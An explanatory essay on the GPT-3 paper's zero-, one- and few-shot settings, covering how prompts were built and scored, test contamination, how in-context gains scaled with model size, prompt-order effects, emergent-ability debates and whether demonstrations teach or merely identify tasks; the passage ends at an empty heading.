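# The GPT-3 paper "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" and its zero-, one- and few-shot settings

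## The four settings the paper compared and how it scored them

GPT-3 is a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI presented in May 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described the model and tested it without retraining it for each task. Instead, they put an instruction, and often one or more worked examples, into the text that the model had to continue. They called these tests "zero-shot", "one-shot" or "few-shot", depending on the number of worked examples.

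A language model is a system trained to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. The pieces are tokens, meaning words or parts of words, and the prediction takes the form of a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Lapata, in *Scaling, Prompting and Few-Shot Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, uses the opening "ICML 2021 is hosted" as an example: "online" might get a probability of 0.20, "virtually" 0.12 and "by" 0.08. Multiplying such probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

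$$P(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining is the long first round of training on general text. It needs no human labels because the right answer is the next token in the text.

### The usual method in 2020, and GPT-2's exception

Most researchers at the time followed pretraining with fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of one task. It typically used thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. For SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, the standard baseline was a BERT-Large model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples.

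Brown and colleagues objected to fine-tuning partly because it requires a new labelled dataset for every task, and for a task like critiquing a short story that is hard to collect. A large model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples can also pick up accidental regularities in that set, in which case its benchmark score exaggerates how well it does the underlying task. People don't need such datasets. Most of us can sort happy sentences from sad ones after a one-line instruction, or at most a couple of examples.

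OpenAI had already tried using a language model without fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) prompted the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to do different tasks using only its input. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article. To get a translation, they listed English sentences with their French equivalents, joined by equals signs, and ended with another English sentence and an equals sign.

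GPT-2's results were mostly poor. It scored 11.5 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations, out of 100) when translating French into English, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. It correctly answered 4.1% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions dataset. It did better on reading comprehension, matching or beating three of four baseline systems on a dataset of conversational questions, though those systems had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs.

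Radford and colleagues called all of this "zero-shot" because no weights changed. But their translation and factual-question prompts contained worked examples, so the name was a little misleading. Brown and colleagues point out the ambiguity in a footnote, and their more precise terms partly resolve it. They took the prompting method itself from GPT-2, as an anonymous referee noted in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

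### The definitions

Brown and colleagues arrange four settings by how much task-specific data each one needs.

- **Fine-tuning** updates the weights on a labelled dataset for the task. They left this out for GPT-3, though they thought it promising.
- **Few-shot** means that the prompt contains K demonstrations, each an input with its correct answer, followed by one input without an answer. No weights change. K usually lay between 10 and 100, because that is how many examples fit into GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens.
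- **One-shot** is the same with K = 1, plus a description of the task in ordinary language.
- **Zero-shot** leaves only the description.

Their illustration is a translation task. Written out as text, the prompts look like this:

```
K = 0   Translate English to French:
        cheese =>

K = 1   Translate English to French:
        sea otter => loutre de mer
        cheese =>

K = 3   Translate English to French:
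        sea otter => loutre de mer
        peppermint => menthe poivrée
        plush giraffe => girafe peluche
        cheese =>
```

The model should continue with "fromage". Fine-tuning could use the same pairs, but the trainer would run the sea otter example through the model, adjust the weights, do the same with peppermint and so on, and then present "cheese =>" by itself. In the few-shot setting, the demonstrations don't change the weights, so the prompt for each test item has to include the examples again.

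Brown and colleagues name one-shot separately, though it is few-shot with a single example, because researchers who hire workers online to produce data commonly give them one example of what they want. Without an example, the request may be unclear even to a human. Their example is a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which doesn't specify the columns. They call zero-shot "unfairly hard" in some such cases, yet they regard one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, as the fairest comparison with human performance. They still put most of the emphasis on the few-shot results because many of them came close to those of fine-tuned models.

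The terms "few-shot" and "zero-shot" are older than GPT-3. In machine learning, "few-shot" had meant that only a few labelled examples were available for a new task, however the learner used them, and many few-shot methods adjusted the model's weights. "Zero-shot" had usually meant handling a category or task with no labelled examples. Brown and colleagues counted only the examples in the prompt and required the weights to stay fixed. They still considered their usage similar to the older one, because both involve broad experience of many tasks followed by quick adaptation to a new one.

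### From probabilities to a score

For each test item, Brown and colleagues drew K demonstrations at random from the task's training set, separated them with one or two line breaks, and appended the item without its answer. LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, has no labelled training set, so they drew its demonstrations from the development set, which is labelled data kept aside for making design choices. The original Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun to resolve, had only one set of items, so they drew the demonstrations from that set.

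More demonstrations usually helped, but not always. Where a task had separate development and test sets, the team therefore tried a few values of K on the development set and ran the best one on the test set. The settings sometimes differed in prompt format as well as in K. On LAMBADA, only the one-shot and few-shot prompts used a fill-in-the-blank format. GPT-3 scored lower one-shot (72.5%) than zero-shot (76.2%), but reached 86.4% few-shot.

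On multiple-choice tasks, the team didn't have GPT-3 write an answer but appended each option to the prompt in turn and compared the probabilities the model gave them. Longer options tend to get lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies in another number below one, so for most tasks the team compared the probability per token. For ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, they instead divided each option's probability by its probability after only "Answer:", which removes the advantage of phrases that are likely in any context.

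Take an invented item: "Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?", with the options "oxygen" and "carbon dioxide". Suppose that "oxygen" is one token and "carbon dioxide" two, and that the model yields these (equally invented) probabilities:

| Option | Token probabilities | Product | Per token (geometric mean) | Probability after bare "Answer:" | Product divided by that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
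| oxygen | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 500 |
| carbon dioxide | 0.15, then 0.90 | 0.135 | 0.37 | 0.0001 | 1,350 |

The same model gets the item wrong when scored by the plain product and right when scored by either of the corrected measures. Only the listed options are compared, so the result would be the same even if GPT-3 gave some third word, such as "sunlight", the highest probability.

The team scored yes-or-no tasks the same way, but gave the labels meaningful names such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0. For tasks that called for a free answer, GPT-3 generated one by beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations (four here) and ends with the most probable, adjusted for length. The team then compared the output with the reference answer using the dataset's customary measure, such as exact match or BLEU. They reported test-set results where the test set was public.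 Where it was private, they reported development-set results, except for a few datasets, including SuperGLUE, for which they managed to submit answers to the official server.

### Prompts chosen with the help of more examples

Brown and colleagues used development sets to choose K and to decide which three datasets should get the special normalisation. A development set consists of labelled examples, so they used more labelled data than the K demonstrations in the prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this "tuned" few-shot learning and argue that it shouldn't be called few-shot. They define "true" few-shot learning as the setting where the handful of examples is all the labelled data there is, and the tester must use it to choose the prompt as well as to fill it. They distinguish both from the older research practice of learning from many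 small datasets across a family of tasks, which they call "multi-distribution".

Perez and colleagues' main experiment tested how well one can choose a prompt under the true condition. They used LAMA, a benchmark of facts such as Dante's birthplace, sorted into 41 relations, with about a dozen candidate wordings for each relation. They tested nine models, from 82 million parameters up to the largest GPT-3. For each relation they had five labelled examples and two standard ways of using them to pick a wording. Cross-validation puts four of the examples into the prompt, measures the loss $-\log p(y\mid x)$ on the correct answer to the fifth, and repeats this with each example held out in turn. Minimum description length adds the examples one by one and measures the loss on each given those before it. Both methods pick the wording with the lowest average loss. Since the order of examples also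 affects a model's answers, they averaged over all 120 orders.

Neither criterion worked well. The chosen wordings scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best wording, the one a tester with plenty of held-out examples would have found, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, against 9% for a random pick. Across models, choosing a prompt this way carried roughly a 27% chance of losing about 13% in accuracy compared with an average prompt. On the smaller models, going from five examples to as many as 40 brought no consistent improvement. Perez and colleagues conclude that earlier work, including the GPT-3 paper, had significantly overestimated what language models can do from a few examples. They recommend counting every validation example as part of the data a method uses.

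It is harder to say how much lower GPT-3's published scores should be as a result. LAMA tests the recall of facts and wasn't one of the GPT-3 paper's benchmarks. Perez and colleagues repeated the exercise on three SuperGLUE tasks, with only three or four candidate prompts each, and the chosen prompt again nearly always did worse than the best one. Those tasks are a small part of the GPT-3 paper's list, though, and tuning the prompt doesn't always help. On one of the three, judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings and GPT-3 stayed at chance, with 49.4%. The fine-tuned models it was compared with had development sets too, so that comparison is not obviously unfair. Perez and colleagues' results most weaken the claim that a few dozen labelled examples are enough to get the reported score.

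Within months, Schick and Schütze (2021) replied in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, arguing that one needn't find the best prompt if one can use many at once. Their method, PET, fine-tunes a separate model for each of several prompts on the same few examples, uses these models together to label more texts, and trains a final classifier on those labels. With 10 or 100 labelled examples and 23 prompts per task, PET beat even the best single prompt, and its performance barely dropped when more than half of the prompts were deliberate nonsense. On RAFT, a benchmark of eleven practical tasks without labelled development sets, PET performed close to non-expert humans on seven.

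This is good evidence that few-shot learning in the older sense can work under the strict condition. It provides little evidence about GPT-3's setting, because PET changes the weights and, in most of these experiments, also relies on unlabelled texts. It is also questionable whether the result counts as "true" few-shot learning, because Schick and Schütze worked out their best practices on three other datasets before turning to RAFT, and Perez and colleagues would classify a method configured on other datasets as multi-distribution learning.

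### Test items in the training data

GPT-3's training text came largely from the web, and so do many benchmarks. Brown and colleagues tried to delete from the training data whatever overlapped with their development and test sets, but a bug in the filter let some overlaps through. By the time they knew, retraining the model would have cost too much. (One of the NeurIPS referees complained that the submitted version disclosed the bug only in an appendix.)

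The GPT-3 team measured whether overlap between the benchmarks and the training data had inflated the model's scores. For each benchmark, they flagged every item that shared 13 consecutive words with the training data, or that appeared there in full if it was shorter, and scored GPT-3 again on the remaining items. A lower score on this clean subset would suggest that memorised items had inflated the original result. The check flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores barely changed. The flags were often false positives. In three reading-comprehension datasets, the check flagged over 90% of items, but in every case the team inspected by hand, the training data contained only the source passage, without the questions and answers. The team dropped five language-modelling benchmarks because they were almost entirely in the training data.

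Brown and colleagues marked two results with an asterisk. One was for PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical know-how. The check flagged 29% of its items, and GPT-3 scored 3 percentage points lower on the rest. That drop matters because GPT-3's few-shot score of 82.8% beat the fine-tuned record by only 3.4 points. Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged items were just easier, because a model 25 times smaller, with much less room for memorising, showed a similar drop, but they admitted that they couldn't prove it. The other was for the Winograd schemas, where the check flagged 45% of the items and the score was 2.6% lower on the rest. The training data definitely contained 132 of the 273 schemas, though in a different format from the test's. But a difference of that size on about 150 clean schemas comes to about four answers.

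"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" argues that memorisation had little effect overall because scores on many benchmarks hardly changed on the clean subset, and because the small models' scores shifted by the same amount as GPT-3's. It concedes that a clean subset might happen to be easier than the full set, which would hide the effect of memorisation, but it would be strange for the two effects to cancel out so often. This argument seems persuasive for the benchmarks as a group but less so for PIQA. Memorised items would presumably raise zero-shot scores too, so the problem affects comparisons between GPT-3 and other systems more than the difference that demonstrations make.

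Later work gives some support to both parts of that judgement. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on that model family, includes a similar analysis based on runs of eight tokens. PIQA had high overlap and a high estimated gain from it, while SQuAD, one of the reading-comprehension sets, had high overlap but no gain. However, these results concern Llama's training data rather than GPT-3's, and easy items could distort this comparison just as they could the earlier one.

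Matching runs of words can also miss paraphrases, which *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) points out can carry the same meaning without sharing a run of words. Brown and colleagues' clean subsets may therefore include items whose paraphrases were in GPT-3's training data. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that this kind of matching was still the most widely used contamination check three years after GPT-3.

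## In-context learning as an inner loop, and how its gains grew with model size

Brown and colleagues described few-shot prompting as the inner of two nested loops of learning. The outer loop is pretraining. It runs once, over 300 billion tokens in GPT-3's case, and adjusts the weights θ so that the training text becomes more probable:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[-\sum_i \log p_\theta(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\Big]$$

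The inner loop runs whenever someone gives the finished model a prompt. Now θ stays fixed. The model takes in K demonstrations and a new input x, and computes the probability of an answer y in a forward pass, meaning a run of the text through the network:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_K,y_K,x)$$

Both formulas use the same function. GPT-3 has no separate mechanism for demonstrations, which it treats as earlier text. Whatever the model picks up from them exists only in its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it processes the text.

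According to Brown and colleagues, training on the first formula makes a model good at the second because ordinary text sometimes contains the same small task several times in a row. In a phrasebook or a page of sums, the first few items help predict the next one, so a model that uses them gets a lower loss.

Explicit meta-learning works differently. Researchers design a family of tasks and train a system across all of them, so that it will adapt quickly to a new one. For a language model, the outer loop would then minimise the inner loop's own loss, averaged over tasks T from the designed collection:

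$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_K,y_K,x)\big]$$

Some methods change the model's weights in the inner loop. MAML, a well-known example, looks for starting weights from which a few training steps on a new task work well. RL², a reinforcement learning method, instead keeps the weights fixed and adapts through the network's activations. Brown and colleagues thought their approach was closest in structure to RL², except that nobody had designed the tasks.

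In a footnote, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" defines "meta-learning" as the whole two-loop structure and "in-context learning" as the inner loop. Both terms are meant to leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining.

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of inner and outer loops to any number of loops, each updating at its own rate. They treat pretraining itself as in-context learning with the whole training set as the context. On their account, a transformer, the type of network GPT-3 is, has only the two extreme rates. Its attention layers respond to every new token, and its other main layers never change after training. This account redescribes the system but doesn't establish how much a given model learns in the inner loop.

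### What eight models gained from demonstrations

To see how in-context learning changes with scale, Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same basic design, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They trained all eight on the same number of tokens, with the same context window. The largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the next largest, while the other steps are about two- or threefold, so a large difference in performance between the top two models is less sudden than it looks.

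Brown and colleagues' first piece of evidence is a toy task in which the model must remove stray symbols from a word, turning "r e!c.i p r o.c a/l" into "reciprocal". They plotted accuracy against the number of demonstrations, K, with and without a natural-language instruction. Accuracy rose with more demonstrations and with the instruction, and the curves were steeper for larger models. Brown and colleagues called these plots "in-context learning curves", though the model's weights stay fixed as K increases. They said the task was an especially striking case, but that the same trends held for most of the other tasks.

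A second plot averages 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy. Zero-shot performance improved steadily with model size, and few-shot performance improved faster. Brown and colleagues warned against treating this average as "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself", which seems right, since it mixes tasks with different chance levels and room for improvement. In the introduction, they described the widening gap as "perhaps suggesting" that larger models are better meta-learners, but in the plot's caption they wrote more confidently that it was "demonstrating" that larger models are better at in-context learning.

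On SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 demonstrations per task, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT-Large and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. GPT-3 beat BERT-Large on four of the eight tasks, but the margins varied widely. It was about 20 points ahead on COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event (92.0 against 70.6), and 20 points behind on WiC, the word-sense task on which it stayed at chance.

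The benefit of demonstrations varied just as much. On two sets of factual questions, GPT-3 went from 14.4% zero-shot to 41.5% few-shot on WebQuestions, but only from 64.3% to 71.2% on TriviaQA. Brown and colleagues saw "no clear in-context learning" on the original Winograd schemas, where it went from 88.3% to 88.6%.

### Reading the gap between zero-shot and few-shot

The argument that larger models are better meta-learners starts from a gap that widens with size. Brown and colleagues published scores for every model, and subtracting the zero-shot score from the few-shot score shows that the gap widens on some tasks only:

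| Few-shot minus zero-shot, in points | 125M | 1.3B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | +3.7 | +15.0 | +25.3 | +27.1 |
| TriviaQA | +2.8 | +12.4 | +15.7 | +6.9 |
| LAMBADA | −20.7 | −6.6 | +8.8 | +10.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| German to English (BLEU) | +1.2 | +25.6 | +14.3 | +13.4 |

The WebQuestions results fit well with the claim that gains from in-context learning grew with model size. On TriviaQA, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores more than halved from the second-largest model to the largest, because the zero-shot score jumped from 41.8% to 64.3%. On LAMBADA, the few-shot format lowered the smallest model's score by about 20 points and raised the largest model's by about 10, but the 2.7-billion-parameter model had already gained 11, so the gain did not grow beyond that size.

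The translation row has a further problem because the zero-shot and few-shot prompts had different formats. The zero-shot prompts were questions ("What is the English translation of..."), while the few-shot prompts paired sentences with an equals sign. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 3.6 BLEU with the question and 24.7 after a single demonstration. One sentence pair could not have taught it German, so the model could already translate and the zero-shot prompt failed to bring that out.

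Even where the gap does widen, larger models may not be better at learning from the prompt. Suppose a small model can answer 10% of the questions on a quiz and a large one can answer 50%. Without demonstrations, each model puts only half of those answers in a form the scorer accepts, and with demonstrations it does so for all of them. The small model gains 5 points and the large one 25, though both learned the same thing from the prompt. I find this explanation quite plausible for WebQuestions, where Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions or the style of the answers were unfamiliar to GPT-3.

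*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The drop indicates how much the model benefits from the text in between. After a brief phase change during training, the drop was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, and other token positions gave similar results. This is evidence against the claim that larger models always use context more. It's weaker evidence about few-shot tasks, because the measure covers ordinary text, and because a large model starts from a lower loss, so an equal drop may be harder to achieve.

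Model size doesn't neatly predict the benefit of demonstrations in more recent models either. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) compares zero and three demonstrations on tasks with strict output requirements. In the Qwen family, the models with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters benefited, but those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion did not. These models were already trained to follow instructions, though, so this isn't a clean repeat of the GPT-3 comparison.

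### The flat curve, and prompts with thousands of demonstrations

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3*, a post written just after the paper's release, objected that demonstrations after the first hardly helped, though one might expect them to if the model learns from its prompt. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 did better with one demonstration than with none, but after that the plot was "a pretty flat line". The plot also had no error bars and set development-set scores beside reference lines from the test set. nostalgebraist found the symbol-removal curves more impressive, but still thought the researchers showed little interest in progressive learning over the course of a text. In a later comment on the post, nostalgebraist added that the "meta-learning" framing had caused a lot of confusion.

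This objection holds for some tasks but not others. The line in Brown and colleagues' SuperGLUE plot looks flat partly because SuperGLUE points are hard to gain. The plot includes a second BERT model that had trained on about 500,000 extra examples from related tasks before its SuperGLUE training, and it improved on plain BERT-Large by roughly as much as GPT-3 improved from one demonstration to eight. GPT-3 also needed fewer than eight demonstrations per task to pass BERT-Large. Later demonstrations clearly helped on WebQuestions, where GPT-3's score rose from 25.3% with one to 41.5% with 64, but not on ARC's easier science questions, where it scored 71.2% with one and 70.1% with 50.

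GPT-3's context window limited how many demonstrations a prompt could hold. With longer windows, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) were able to use more than 2,000 in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*. Across five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 labels, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by 36.8 points on average. The number of labels helps explain the gain, since ten demonstrations can show at most ten of 151 labels.

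Bertsch and colleagues then tested whether the model was building up an understanding of the task as it read the demonstrations. They changed the attention pattern so that each demonstration could draw only on others nearby, while the test item could still draw on all of them, and accuracy barely fell. They concluded that the model mainly finds and uses relevant examples in the prompt, and gains little from processing the examples together. So the curve can keep rising far without much of the "learning as you go" that nostalgebraist was looking for.

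On the dataset with 151 labels, two of the strongest models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, kept improving beyond the usual few-shot number of examples, then levelled off fairly early. Some of the improvement came from producing fewer labels that weren't on the list.

Later results suggest that extra demonstrations help when they contain information the model doesn't already have. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests arithmetic with altered rules, which the model has to work out from examples. GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano kept improving up to about 32 demonstrations, while Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters showed no clear improvement with as many as 512. The GPT-5 models also reason at length before answering, so the difference may not be due to size. On standard academic tests, for which models are already well prepared, *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat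 Sheet* (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with hundreds of demonstrations than with a handful, partly because it made more formatting errors.

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, distinguished tasks that a model can do by finding a similar example from tasks that require understanding all of the examples. The best models did well on the first kind with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, but many models got much worse on the second kind at only 16,000.

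Too many examples can hurt performance, even when the examples are good. In an experiment in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), adding high-quality demonstrations helped at first, but as the prompt grew, performance fell below that of a prompt with no demonstrations. By contrast, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that every model tested on a task of tracking positions in a graph did better with demonstrations than without, and that the gains gradually levelled off as the number of demonstrations rose to 32.

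Developers can train for this ability directly. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a model given further pretraining to learn from many examples in the prompt. Its accuracy rose by more than 15% between 8 and 512 demonstrations, compared with about 1.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 4.7% for GPT-5-mini. This training moves back towards explicit meta-learning, and the result suggests that ordinary pretraining leaves much of the inner loop's potential unused.

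### Format and order

A few-shot score also depends on the order of the demonstrations. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, changed only the order of the same few examples. In some orders a model came near the best published results, and in others it did no better than guessing. This happened at every model size they tried, and an order that worked for one model didn't carry over to another. *Order Matters* (2025), which reviews this literature, puts the effect on GPT-3's accuracy at tens of percentage points.

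The published GPT-3 scores don't show most of this variation. Brown and colleagues drew new demonstrations for each test item (except on two SuperGLUE tasks), so good and bad orders averaged out. This makes the average more reliable, but someone using one fixed prompt could get much better or much worse results.

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) offers a partial remedy. A prompt can tilt a model towards certain labels whatever the input is. Its method measures this tilt by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", and then adjusts the label probabilities to correct for it. On AG News, where the task is to sort news stories by topic, GPT-3's accuracy with four demonstrations rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations fell from 10.9 points to 1.3.

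On AG News, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores barely widens with model size once the correction is applied. Eight demonstrations had originally raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's score by 6 points over zero-shot and GPT-3's by 35. The corrected gains were 9.5 and 10.4 points, so almost all of GPT-3's apparent advantage in learning came from a badly biased zero-shot prompt. GPT-3 did get more from its demonstrations on CB, a SuperGLUE task about whether one statement follows from another, where the corrected gains were 3 points for the smaller model and 17 for GPT-3.

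The order of demonstrations matters less in longer prompts, but it still has an effect. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling ten. But when they grouped the demonstrations by label, accuracy on the 151-label dataset fell by 25.7 points at the longest prompt length.

### How exact-match scoring produces jumps

On some tasks, few-shot accuracy stayed near zero in smaller models and then rose sharply in larger ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) made such cases famous, and "emergent" came to describe an ability that large models have, small models lack, and nobody could have predicted from the small models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jump usually results from how the tasks are scored.

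Suppose an answer is four tokens long and the scorer accepts it only if all four are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴:

| Model | Per-token accuracy | Exact match on four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Per-token accuracy improves by 0.20 and then by 0.15, so progress is slowing down. Exact match improves by 0.28 and then by 0.40, so it seems to be speeding up. Schaeffer and colleagues put this in general form. If the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, with constants c > 0 and α < 0, then accuracy on an answer of L tokens is about

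$$\text{Accuracy}(N)\approx \Big(\exp\big(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\big)\Big)^{L}$$

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition with two demonstrations. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test items and found that the small models' accuracy was above chance, but too low for a small test to detect. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and all-or-nothing multiple choice. They concede that errors on neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but the approximation that assumes independence matched the observed pattern.

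A smoother measure isn't always better, because it can hide a real threshold, just as a jagged one can create a false one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already checked three tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple choice. The score is the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. If questions have four options and the correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option a quarter gets 0.75. The second score is half the first, even though neither model has connected any question with its answer.

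*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) adds evidence from training the same addition model many times with different random starting points. The results fell into clusters whether they were scored by exact match or by a continuous measure. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps.

Exact-match scoring can also make equal gains in per-token accuracy look larger in a larger model. Say demonstrations raise per-token accuracy by 0.10 in two models, from 0.50 to 0.60 in the small one and from 0.80 to 0.90 in the large one. On four-token answers, the small model gains 7 points and the large one 25. The large model could still be said to have learned more, since it halved its per-token errors and the small one removed only a fifth of them. Which model learned more therefore depends on the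 scale one picks, and the benchmark scores don't determine which scale is right. Multiple-choice tasks avoid this particular effect because the scorer compares whole options, and on those tasks the gains from demonstrations varied. At the largest size, demonstrations raised the OpenBookQA score from 57.6% to 65.4% but the COPA score only from 91% to 92%, and on HellaSwag they made almost no difference at any size.

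## Whether the demonstrations taught a task or identified a known one

Brown and colleagues list among the limitations of their work the uncertainty about whether GPT-3 learned tasks from its demonstrations or only recognised them. They describe a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training text already contained examples just like those in the test. Further along, the model knows the task in another format, or adapts a general task it knows, such as question answering, to a particular style. At the far end, it learns a skill entirely from the prompt.

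"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggested that how much GPT-3 learned a task from the demonstrations, rather than recognizing it from training, might vary from task to task. Translation clearly had to be learned in pretraining, while unscrambling words and using made-up ones seemed the most likely to be learned from scratch. According to the paper, it isn't even clear what humans learn from scratch.

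### Unscrambling words

Brown and colleagues built five tasks in which the model sees a distorted word and must give the original. They tested 10,000 common words per task, with 100 demonstrations in the few-shot prompts. GPT-3 got these percentages right:

| Task | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
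| Undo a rotation of the letters | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagram, first and last two letters in place | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.91 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Anagram, only first and last letter in place | criroptuon → corruption | 2.28 | 8.62 | 15.1 |
| Reverse the word | stcejbo → objects | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Their argument for learning has two premises:

1. Without demonstrations, GPT-3 can rarely do any of these tasks.
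2. The tasks are so artificial that the training text is unlikely to contain them.
3. Therefore GPT-3 really does appear to learn them at test time.

Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 learned the word-scrambling tasks from the demonstrations, because it couldn't do them zero-shot and they were unlikely to appear in its training data. They admitted that they couldn't confirm the second premise. The first is true, but it supports the conclusion only if a zero-shot failure means that the model lacks the skill. The model may instead have failed because the request was unclear, a problem the paper itself raises with the example of asking someone for a table of sprint records. On the task of removing symbols inserted between a word's letters, a single demonstration accounts for 37 of the 59 points gained between the zero-shot and few-shot settings. One word pair can hardly teach a model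 to spell "succession", but it can show that the answer should be an ordinary word without the inserted symbols.

The other 99 demonstrations added 22 points, a gain that is harder to attribute to a clearer request. Still, several rules may fit a single example, so more examples could also have clarified the task gradually.

GPT-3 almost never managed to reverse the letters of a word, even though the rule is simple and 100 demonstrations leave little doubt about what the user wants. One likely reason is that GPT-3 processes text as tokens that average about 0.7 of a word, so it has no direct access to the letters. Demonstrations apparently couldn't make up for that. Its successes on the other tasks probably fall between learning a new task and identifying a known one, with GPT-3 combining operations it could already perform in a way it had seldom or never seen.

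The evidence from made-up words is more limited. Given the definition of "farduddle" (to jump up and down really fast), GPT-3 wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister doing "crazy farduddles". It did about as well with four other words. nostalgebraist found this more remarkable than most of the paper's experiments and couldn't see why the researchers hadn't tested a larger sample.

### Fifty examples of addition

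The same question applies to arithmetic, which the training text certainly does contain. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 34.2% zero-shot, 65.5% one-shot and 80.4% few-shot. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 addition problems in the test and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorised many of the answers. Its mistakes also looked like failed calculations, such as not carrying a 1.

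If GPT-3 was really calculating, nostalgebraist saw two ways it might do so. It might have learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text, in which case the demonstrations would add no information, since its ability would already depend on the plus sign having its usual meaning. Or it might have a general ability to work out the rules of any formal system, including fake arithmetics where the plus sign means something else. Demonstrations would then matter a great deal, but such an ability would be astonishing in a language model, and ordinary addition would be a poor way to show it. The prompts contained 50 solved problems, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could rule out that the first 49 had not, apart from "Trollish formal systems that look like addition 98% of the time".

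The dilemma is a strong objection to calling these results learning, but it assumes that a model that can add will do so whenever it is given a sum. In the text that models learn to continue, people sometimes get sums wrong or reply with something other than a number. Correct examples make a correct answer more likely. This fits two-digit addition well, where one demonstration raised the score from 76.9% to 99.6%. It's less clear why 49 more examples add 15 points on three-digit addition, though a longer run of correct answers may make another one still more likely. Brown and colleagues hedged here too, writing that the results suggest adaptation to the task "or at the very least recognition" of it matters. The altered arithmetic in *MatheMagic* comes closer to testing nostalgebraist's argument, and there the later demonstrations did help the GPT-5 models.

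### Instructions in place of demonstrations

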